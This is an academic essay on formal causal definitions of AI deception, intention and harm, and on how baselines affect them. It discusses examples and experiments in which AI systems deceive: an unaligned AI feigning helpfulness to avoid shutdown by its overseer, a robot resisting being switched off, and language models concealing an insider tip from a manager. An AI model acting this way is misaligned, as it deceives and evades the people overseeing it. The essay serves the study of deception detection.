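# Causal-model definitions of AI deception and the baselines built into them

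## Causal models, counterfactuals and the idea of a baseline

Deception, intention and harm are causal notions. To deceive someone is, on most accounts, to cause them to believe something false, and to harm someone is to cause them to be worse off. Researchers in artificial intelligence want definitions exact enough to apply to a program's behaviour, and several have written theirs using causal models, which are systems of equations for working out what would have happened had something gone differently. Such a definition compares what an agent did with something else, called the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can change whether the agent's behaviour meets the definition.

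A buyer asks a car dealer's AI system about an engine. The AI truthfully replies that the engine passed an inspection in March, but leaves out that it failed another in June. The buyer goes home believing that the engine is sound. If the AI had reported both inspections, the buyer would have known better, so the answer seems to have caused this false belief. But if the AI had said nothing, the answer's absence would have made no difference, because the car was clean, the price was fair, and this buyer would have assumed the engine was sound anyway. The two comparisons differ only in their baseline, which is what the AI is imagined to have done instead.

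### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, equations that determine each variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over background conditions. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, write each equation as $x_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, e_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes in the model and $e_i$ for background noise. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the background conditions. A complete assignment of values to those conditions is a *setting* (some authors write "context"). Given a setting, the equations determine the value of every variable.

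The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. If the igniter is on and the meat is in place, the model needs only three variables. $C$ is 1 if the gas is connected and 0 if not. $K$ is the position of the knob, from 0 (off) to 3 (high). $M$ is how well cooked the meat is, from 0 (raw) through 1 (rare) to 3 (well done). The equation for $M$ is $M = C \times K$. Suppose the gas is connected with probability 0.9.

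An *intervention* on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. It can therefore change the variable's effects but not its causes. In the encyclopedia's fuller model, which has a separate variable for the flame, somebody might intervene by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. This sets the flame to low and the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob put it.

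The result of an intervention is easy to predict here. If the cook turns the knob to high, the meat will be well done with probability 0.9. It is harder to answer a *counterfactual* question, which is about what would have happened in a case that has already gone another way. For example, if the cook turned the knob to low and the meat came out rare, would it have been well done on high? The standard procedure for answering such questions, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps.

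1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Rare meat is possible only if the gas was connected, so the probability of $C = 1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.
2. Change the action. Replace $K = 1$ with $K = 3$.
3. Recompute. $M = 1 \times 3 = 3$, so the meat would certainly have been well done (own calculation).

If the meat had come out raw on low, we would have inferred in the first step that the gas bottle was disconnected, and turning the knob to high would have changed nothing.

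The first step in evaluating a counterfactual also requires more than experiments can supply. Suppose half of all patients recover with a certain pill and half recover without it. In one model, the pill does nothing, and the same patients recover either way. In another, it cures everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keeps ill everyone who would have recovered. A randomised trial fits both models equally well. But for a patient who took the pill and stayed ill, the probability that skipping it would have helped is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second (own calculation). As Richens and colleagues point out, such a counterfactual concerns two incompatible states of the same person, which nobody can measure together, so data alone cannot settle it. Someone has to supply the equations, so every verdict in this field depends on a model even before the question of a baseline arises.

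### Decisions, utilities and other agents

The grill model does not represent anyone making choices or caring how the meat turns out. An *influence diagram* adds *decision variables*, which an agent controls, and *utility variables*, whose sum the agent tries to maximize on average. The remaining variables are chance variables. Arrows into a decision variable, called *information links*, show what the agent observes before acting. A decision variable has no equation until the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) attaches equations and background conditions to such a diagram. Once a policy is specified, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which the policy and setting together determine everything that happens.

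Their example is a system that recommends videos. The user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability one half, and an information link lets the system see which. The system can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their preference, and the system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Matching the preference and always showing addictive content are then equally good policies for the system. The addictive policy makes no difference to whether the user watches, in any setting, compared with matching the preference, but it does make a difference for the half of users who prefer drama compared with showing everybody comedy (own calculation).

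A *structural causal game* extends the diagram to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework, and its leading example shows a difficulty that one-agent models don't have. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard one away.

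This game has several equilibria, combinations of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In one of them, no worker goes to university, and the system hires everyone who stayed away and would reject anyone who went. The worker gets 5. Suppose instead that the worker goes to university whatever their temperament, which lowers their payoff by 1.5 on average. If the hiring system keeps its policy, the worker gets no job and ends at −1.5. If the system can take account of the change before settling on a policy, it hires graduates, and the worker ends at 3.5. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change "post-policy" and the second "pre-policy". Both are reasonable readings of "what if the worker had gone to university?", but their payoffs differ by 5 points. So we sometimes have to specify both the alternative action and whether others can react to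 it.

### But-for causes

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In a model, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of $Y = y$ if both actually hold and setting $X$ to some other value $x'$ would have changed $Y$.

Under the but-for test, a variable's value is a cause of an outcome if some other value would have changed that outcome. A variable with two values has only one alternative to consider. But an AI system could say an enormous number of things to a customer, and at least one of them would nearly always have changed the customer's mind. Read literally, the test therefore makes almost any utterance a but-for cause of almost any belief the listener has on the subject afterwards. To get a useful verdict, one has to restrict the alternatives, which means choosing a baseline.

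Whether one event caused another can seem to depend on the alternative it is compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop empty-handed, but not if it was paying for the same cake. Jonathan Schaffer's answer is that causal claims have four places, two of them usually unstated: this rather than that caused this rather than that. David Lewis, whose work founded the modern counterfactual theory, held that context changes which causes are worth mentioning, but not what causes what. Schaffer's account is more useful for formal definitions, whoever is right about the metaphysics, because nobody can compute the result of an alternative without specifying it.

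The but-for test also fails when there is a backup cause. If Billy would have broken the window had Suzy not thrown her rock, her throw was not a but-for cause of the breakage, even though her rock broke the glass. Definitions of *actual cause* address this problem by holding some other variables at the values they actually took. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call the version by Joseph Halpern and Pearl perhaps the most prominent definition today. Whether an event counts as an actual cause still depends on the model. *Causes and Explanations* gives a definition of this kind, under which an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one.

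### Deception and harm as philosophers define them

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) draws on the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception, under which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The older, stricter definition required the deceiver to think the belief false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* illustrates why Carson loosened it with an example in which Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. The argument is that Michael has deceived her even though he did not believe the bridge was dangerous.

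In this sense, an attempt to deceive only counts as deception if someone forms a false belief. A true statement can deceive if it is chosen for its false implication, which philosophers call a *palter*. The car dealer's AI paltered if it intended to create the false belief.

The baseline becomes explicit in two proposed extensions of deception, which cover sustaining a false belief and deceiving by omission. Some philosophers count sustaining a false belief as deception, and in 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed testing for it by asking whether the person would have given up the belief "but for the act". They also held that one can deceive by omission, by letting someone go on believing what one could have corrected. Omission is difficult for any causal definition to handle. Silence can never deceive if silence is the baseline, because it is then compared with itself, but it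 deceives quite often if the baseline is telling the person everything relevant.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disagrees, arguing that behavioural definitions may be good enough to classify risks but are too coarse to establish that a model chose its output because the output would mislead. A definition without intention still has a baseline, because "induces" is a causal verb. The beliefs a signal induces are those the receiver would not have had given a different signal, or none.

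Formal work on harm starts from the *counterfactual comparative account*. In the standard formulation, set out in Carlson (2018), an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off had it not occurred, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. The obvious alternative is the temporal account, on which a person suffers harm when she is worse off than before. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh) reports that few take this account seriously because the counterexamples look fatal. A doctor who slows an incurable disease does the patient no harm, even though she is worse off than she was last year.

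"Had it not occurred" still doesn't specify what would have occurred instead. Richens and colleagues adopt the account but replace the phrase with a specific alternative. They suggest measuring the harm a medicine does by comparing it with a placebo, and the harm of a negligent medical decision by comparing it with standard clinical policy. The grill example shows that the choice of alternative can determine whether an action counts as a benefit or a harm. Suppose a diner rates rare meat at 3, medium at 2, well done at 1 and raw at 0, and the cook, with the gas connected, turns the knob to high, which makes the meat well done. The cook has benefited the diner by 1 compared with leaving the grill off, which would leave the meat raw, but harmed the diner by 2 compared with turning it to low, which would make the meat rare (own calculation).

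In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that the counterfactual account of harm goes wrong in most standard cases. He holds that in most of them it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. A causal model with a named alternative gives an answer in such cases because the modeller has stipulated the alternative and the equations, so anyone persuaded by Wingårdh's objection can fairly ask what justifies the stipulation.

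### Kinds of baseline

Formal definitions use four kinds of baseline, and a single definition may use several. The car dealer's AI can illustrate all four.

A *default action* is a single act whose results we compare with those of the act taken, in the same setting. The default could be saying nothing or reporting both inspections. Everything before the answer stays the same.

A *reference policy* is an alternative rule of behaviour, such as "report every inspection on record". It applies to all the cars and buyers the AI might meet, so the comparison covers many possible situations, not just the one that occurred. It may also change how others behave. Buyers who know that the AI reports every failed inspection can take silence about failures as good news, which they could not do if they knew it reported none.

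A *default utility* is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm, and it does not depend on what else the AI could have done. If a buyer asks an AI about a car, for example, the default might be the position of someone whose car is worth what they paid. The test is whether the buyer ended up worse off than that. Whether the AI's answer caused the shortfall is a separate question.

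The last kind consists of the variables held fixed while the action changes. Suppose a warier buyer would have hired a mechanic if the AI had said nothing, but the AI's reassuring answer persuaded the buyer not to. If silence is the default action and every other variable is free to respond, the mechanic comes, finds the fault and prevents the false belief, so the answer caused that belief. Now suppose silence is still the default action, but the mechanic's absence is held fixed, as it actually was. If the buyer would then have judged the car by its appearance and still formed the false belief, the answer no longer counts as its cause.

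## Intention: which alternative the agent is compared with

If deceiving somebody means misleading them intentionally, the car dealer's AI deceived the buyer only if it caused the buyer's false belief and that belief was part of the reason for the AI's answer. To test the second condition, formal definitions of intention use a counterfactual about whether the agent would still have preferred to act as it did if its choice could not have affected the outcome. That depends on what else the agent could have done, so the definitions need a set of alternatives, and changing the set can change whether the agent counts as intending the outcome.

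### Blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define both blame and intention in structural causal models, using different alternatives for each. Their agent has a utility function and a probability distribution over settings. Blame starts from how much likelier the action made the outcome. Write $\Pr(\varphi_a)$ for the probability that outcome $\varphi$ occurs if the agent does $a$. For an alternative $a'$, let

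$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi_a) - \Pr(\varphi_{a'})\big).$$

The degree of blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ scales this difference down if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, and $N$ is larger than any of those costs. A larger $N$ gives costs less weight. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the agent's alternatives.

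Suppose Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but did nothing, and Tom died. Then $\delta$ is 1. If Bob's death has a cost of 9, doing nothing has a cost of 0, and $N$ is 10, Bob's blameworthiness is 0.1. If $N$ is 1,000, it is 0.991 (own calculation). In another of the paper's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever, which would give one of them an 80 percent chance of surviving but would not help the other five. Ignoring costs, an agent who doesn't pull the lever has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death (own calculation) and none for the other five.

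Taking the highest value over all alternatives works badly for good outcomes. Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, so the formula gives him a score of 1 for Tom's being alive, but praising him for that would be strange. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a single default action, usually doing nothing.

It also matters whose alternatives we consider. If every fisherman in a village overfishes and the stocks collapse, any one of them fishing less would probably have changed nothing, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness. But if we treat the village as one agent that could have had everyone fish less, its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1.

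Hammond and colleagues extend the definition to structural causal games. In their example, a warehouse robot breaks an item a third of the time if it moves quickly and never breaks one otherwise. Its expected utility is 2 either way, so avoiding the risk would sacrifice no utility, and its blameworthiness for a breakage is the full 1/3. The robot has only two actions, so there is only one comparison to make. For a chatbot, taking the maximum over alternative answers has the same weakness as the but-for test, since some other answer would nearly always have prevented the outcome. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also defines blameworthiness relative to a particular alternative action, which at least makes the comparison explicit.

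### Intending to affect something

Under this definition of blameworthiness, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even without aiming to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might prefer the word "responsible". To define intention, they consider what reasons the agent would still have for the action if some of its results were going to happen anyway.

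An agent intends to affect a set of variables $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ meets two conditions. The first is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_a] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u_{a',\,O' \leftarrow O'_a}\big].$$

The *reference set* $REF(a)$ contains the alternatives with which we compare $a$. The right-hand side is the highest expected utility among these alternatives when the variables in $O'$ keep the values that $a$ would have given them. The second condition is that no proper subset of $O'$ satisfies the inequality.

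In the trolley case, if each death counts as −1, pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it gives −5. If the five were safe anyway, leaving the lever would give 0, which is better than −1, so the agent intends to affect whether the five survive. If the one man were going to die anyway, leaving the lever would give −6. The agent would still pull it, so it does not intend his death (own calculation).

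When an agent has more than two possible actions, someone has to choose which alternatives to compare its action with (the reference set). In one example, a man can take a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because unemployment would be worth less than 7 if he got only one of these without working, but 8 if he got both. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

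A larger reference set can also make an intention disappear. Daniel, a philanthropist, picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and each programme has an overhead of 1. If we compare his choice with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. If we add the other programme to the reference set, a guarantee of 5 schools would make him switch to it, since he would then get 5 schools and 5 clinics. He then counts as intending to support only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this as the wrong answer and recommend comparing his choice with doing nothing.

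In another case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want the larger reference set. An agent saves George, when saving Tom and Jim instead would have ruined a pair of nice new shoes. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to spare the shoes. Sparing the shoes can count as intended only when the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, which they call the "moral" action. They suggest including the actions that seem appropriate from various viewpoints, and accept that people may disagree. This is sensible advice, but it means they choose the reference set partly to get the intuitive verdict, so getting that verdict is not much evidence for the definition.

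So far the definition covers which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values the agent intends them to take. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value only if the action could produce it and no other value the action could produce would be better for the agent. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) finds this condition too demanding, since people often aim for a result that is merely good enough.

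Ashton is mainly concerned with side effects. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone aboard will die. The owner would go shopping instead if the payout were guaranteed, but would still plant the bomb if only the deaths were guaranteed, and so does not intend the deaths. This can still be murder under English law, which recognises *oblique intent*, covering side effects that the agent knows are virtually certain. In Ashton's formal version, a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's plan. This definition doesn't require an alternative action, but it also covers things that would have happened anyway, such as the death of a passenger who was certain to die of an illness that day.

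### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues simplify Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea. In their version, an agent intended an outcome if it would have done just as well by taking some other action, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. They refine this definition in three steps.

The simplest version concerns a single outcome. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

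A single outcome may not be reason enough to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, for a net gain of 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 2, and she would still give. If any two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 4, and she wouldn't (own calculation). The definition therefore allows an outcome to be intended as part of a set if guaranteeing the whole set would change the agent's decision but guaranteeing only part of it would not. Any two benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because adding it to a pair contributes nothing.

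The last refinement excludes lucky outcomes from what an agent intends. A spy in an enemy navy wants the navy's submarines to sail into a minefield, which lies to the east or west depending on the setting, and signals them to go that way. The spy intends a submarine to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east. But in some settings the signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy didn't intend that, because it would have happened whatever the spy had done. So the set of settings in which we guarantee the outcome must also be as small as possible.

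The formal version, Definition 6, applies to policies. An agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables $O$ in setting $e$ if there is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $O$, and for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ a set of settings, such that some policy $\hat\pi$ in the reference set $REF(\pi)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

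$W$ contains a set of settings for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$. The variable takes the value it would have had under $\pi$ in the settings in its set, and follows its usual equation in all others. The set for every variable in $O$ must include the setting $e$, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

Ward and colleagues don't name an alternative policy for the spy, but the choice of alternative affects the settings in which the spy intends the submarine to reach the mines. Suppose a submarine without a signal picks a direction at random. If the alternative is to direct submarines away from the mines, the spy intends the submarine to reach them in every setting where the signal arrives. If the alternative is silence, the spy intends this in only half of those settings, because in the other half the submarine would have gone to the mines anyway (own calculation).

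They show that, for any reference set, an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. The graph can therefore rule out an intention but can't establish one, because whether the agent has the intention depends on the equations, the policy and the alternatives.

The choice of reference policy matters for instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Ward and colleagues conclude that it intends all of these, which satisfies a requirement from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) that an agent who intends an end also intends the necessary means. But if we compare it with a robot that fetches tea and resists being switched off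 in the same way, the resistance occurs under both policies, so under their definition the coffee robot no longer intends it (own calculation). The definition therefore doesn't count a worrying behaviour as intended when the reference policy already includes it.

### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Under that definition, an agent can intend outcomes that it has no influence over, and it can fail to intend the outcome that was plainly its reason for acting. The video recommender from the previous section, which earns utility when the user watches, shows both faults. Suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, that this is the best possible result for the system, and that nothing it shows can make this happen. Because the definition requires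 an intended outcome to be the best one possible, the system intends the viewing that happens when users fall asleep, but not the viewing that it gets by showing addictive videos to people who are awake.

Definition 6 gives the opposite results. A setting where the outcome would have been the same under the reference policy never belongs to the smallest set, because guaranteeing the outcome there gains nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is therefore always an actual cause of any outcome the agent intends, at least in the agent's own model of the world.

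The repair doesn't help when the agent knows that a backup would bring about the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which Jones poisons Smith, but Black would have tried to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. They assume that Jones is unsure about Black. If Jones instead knew that Black would succeed, and cared only about whether Smith died, not using the poison would be just as good for him. Under either definition, he would then not intend the death he caused (own calculation).

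### The recommender recomputed

Without the sleeping users, half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, as before, and everyone watches their preferred genre or anything addictive. Ward and colleagues conclude that a system that always shows addictive videos intentionally causes users to watch, because if users were going to watch regardless, any other policy would be just as good. That reason is correct, but it shows only that a guarantee of watching is sufficient. Definition 6 also requires the smallest sufficient guarantee, which depends on the reference policy, and they do not specify that policy here.

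The reference policy "always show comedy" earns 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for the addictive policy. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would raise its average to 1, while guaranteeing that comedy lovers watch would add nothing, since they already watch. With this reference policy, the system therefore intends to make drama lovers watch but has no such intention for comedy lovers. The table gives the results for this and three other reference policies (own calculation).

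| Reference policy | Its expected utility | Users whom the system intends to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Those who prefer drama |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | Those who prefer comedy |
| Always show the genre the user does not prefer | 0 | All |
| Match the user's preference | 1 | None |

The last row is the helpful policy. It earns as much as the addictive one, so the inequality holds even with nothing guaranteed. The smallest set is therefore empty, and the system intends nothing. The published conclusion that the system intends users to watch holds for all users if the reference set contains both single-genre policies, or the policy of showing the wrong genre. It fails if the helpful policy is the only alternative.

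If the reference set contains both "always show comedy" and the helpful policy, whether there is an intention depends on how we read the minimality condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test smaller sets of variables against the best alternative in the whole reference set, so adding the helpful policy would remove the intention. Definition 6 more naturally reads as testing smaller guarantees against the same alternative that satisfied the inequality. On that reading, adding policies to the set can create intentions but never remove them.

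The exact tie between the two policies isn't essential. Suppose one user in a hundred ignores videos that match their preference but watches addictive ones. The helpful policy then earns 0.99, and when it is the alternative, the system intends only for that one user in a hundred to watch (own calculation). This is a reasonable account of why the system preferred addictive videos to helpful ones, but a poor test of whether it was trying to keep people watching, which it was under both policies.

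Informal versions of the definition can easily leave out the alternative. The practical test in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. This test has no definite answer for the recommender, because if the user is certain to watch, the system has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

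### Testing trained systems

Applying Definition 6 directly requires knowing an AI system's utility function and its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The test is to guarantee an outcome in the environment and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have changed the policy, the system intended the outcome. The system's own new behaviour supplies the alternative, so there is no reference set. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system maximises expected utility under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. The addictive recommender violates the second assumption when the alternative is the helpful policy.

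Ward and colleagues first apply the test to existing experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The full definition requires checking every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't do.

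Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed some outcome. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that it had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

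These are single demonstrations in which the researchers judged for themselves whether the answer had meaningfully changed, and one of them went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that naming it shifted the model's priorities from being helpful to being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ascribing intentions to language models can be much harder than ascribing them to people or animals.

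*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) relies less on any one comparison. It scores a recorded episode by an "intention quotient" and, if the evidence is inconclusive, generates similar scenarios and aggregates the results.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports a more controlled experiment on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and had to say whether it had received non-public information. The prompt said either that the manager, Amy, knew nothing about the trade beyond the report, or that she already knew about the tip. The models' preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy didn't know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. With negatively worded questions, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

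This resembles the test that Ward and colleagues propose, except that they would guarantee that Amy is misled whatever the model reports, whereas here her knowledge makes misleading her impossible. Both remove the model's influence over her belief, but if the model's goal is for her to be misled, their test ensures the goal is met and this one prevents it.

The same experiment also casts some doubt on treating these models as maximizers of a stated goal. Telling the model to maximize returns should have made it less inclined to conceal the tip when concealment would forfeit the gains. Under positively worded questions, the instruction instead raised the preference for concealment by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. This comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had correctly represented the payoffs fell below the study's standard. If the result is right, the behavioural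 test can still detect what these models respond to, but we can't rely on the assumption that would let us read their responses as intentions in the sense of Definition 6.

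## Deception in structural causal games

To deceive someone, an agent must intend to change their decision, and they must also hold a false belief. The causal models described so far represent only what agents observe, do and gain, so they have no variable for belief. Definitions of deception in these models therefore rely on inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, by comparing what it does with what it would have done had it known the truth. What it would have done is another baseline, in addition to the reference policy that intention already requires.

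### The incentive to deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines when one agent, the *signaller*, has an incentive to deceive another, the *target*, about some variable. The definition does not include belief or intention.

The running example is a game between an AI and a human overseer. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the AI knows which it is. It chooses whether to help humans, and the human sees this choice and decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. An aligned AI also gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. The human gains 1 by shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 otherwise.

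In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues examine, the AI always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't help. The AI earns 10 on average and the human earns 0. If the AI helped only when aligned, each would earn 1 (own calculation).

The signaller has an incentive to deceive the target if three things are true at an equilibrium:

1. Some other policy, which would serve the signaller worse against the target's current policy, would have led to a different decision by the target, even after the target had adapted to it.
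2. The signaller would have no such influence if the target could observe the variable directly.
3. The target's decision differs from the one it would make if it observed the variable.

The AI in the example meets all three conditions. If it helped only when aligned, the human would shut down the unaligned half. If the human could see whether the AI was aligned, the AI's behaviour would make no difference. The human would also shut down every unaligned AI, instead of shutting down none as they do now.

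The first condition compares the equilibrium with an alternative policy to which the target can adapt, which Hammond and colleagues call a "pre-policy" change. The alternative can be any worse policy. "Never help" would not show any influence, because it tells the human nothing, and a human who knows nothing does equally well by leaving the AI on (own calculation). But the condition requires only one alternative that does show influence, so it becomes easier to meet as the number of possible policies grows, much like the but-for test.

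Requiring the alternative to be worse avoids the tie that was a problem in the video recommender example. Matching the user's preference is as good for that system as showing addictive videos, so it doesn't qualify as an alternative. Always showing comedy is a valid alternative because it is worse for the system. Half the users would then stop watching, so the system has an incentive to influence whether they watch (own calculation).

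The third condition compares the target with a better-informed version of itself. This baseline is demanding because the signaller can fail to meet it just by being unhelpful. In an example that Ward and colleagues adapt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an AI predicts whether a diamond is in a vault. It can state its prediction plainly or give coordinates too precise for the human to understand. It is rewarded for giving the coordinates, which leave the human guessing. A plain answer would have told the human the truth, so the AI has an incentive to deceive, even though it would receive the same reward if the human guessed correctly. "Incentive" is a strange word for this, and Ward and colleagues describe the deception as a side effect of the AI's pursuit of its goal.

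The signaller doesn't have to know what it is hiding. In another of their games, an AI in a nuclear command system can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The human wants to launch missiles only if the report predicts an attack, and the AI never wants a launch. If the probability of such a report is 0.3, the human won't launch without seeing it. The AI's expected utility is 1 if it withholds the report and 0.4 if it passes it on (own calculation), so it withholds the report and has an incentive to deceive. If the probability is above one half, the human would launch without the report, so the same AI with the same goal passes it on and counts as truthful.

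Ward and colleagues prove that when the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, no policy is better for the target than a truthful one. They regard the breadth of their definition as both a strength and a weakness. An AI with no incentive to deceive in this sense would be very safe to listen to, but we can infer little about what an AI was trying to do from the fact that it meets the definition.

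### The 2023 definition

Ward and colleagues moved closer to Carson's philosophical definition the following year. They set out the new version in a three-page extended abstract, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restated it for use in training. The account here follows those two papers, not the longer *Honesty Is the Best Policy* from the same year. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition $\phi$ if:

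1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. the signaller does not believe $\phi$.

An agent *believes* $\phi$ if it acts as though it knew $\phi$ was true, and would have acted differently had it known $\phi$ was false. Philosophers use the term *acceptance* for acting as if a proposition were certain, and usually distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same because, they argue, acceptance is what matters between agents who have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. The test compares the agent with two hypothetical versions of itself, one that observes that $\phi$ is true and one that observes that it is false. Without the second version, an agent would count as believing every proposition that made no difference to what it did.

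This kind of belief can change even when the evidence doesn't. Suppose a buyer would value a car at \$10,000 if it were sound and \$4,000 if it were faulty, and thinks it is 90 percent likely to be sound. The car is then worth \$9,400 to the buyer, who turns it down at \$9,500. A buyer who knew the car was sound would pay that price, so this buyer doesn't count as believing it is sound. If the price falls to \$9,300, the buyer takes the car. They would do the same if they knew it was sound and would refuse if they knew it was faulty, so they now count as believing it is sound, though their confidence hasn't changed.

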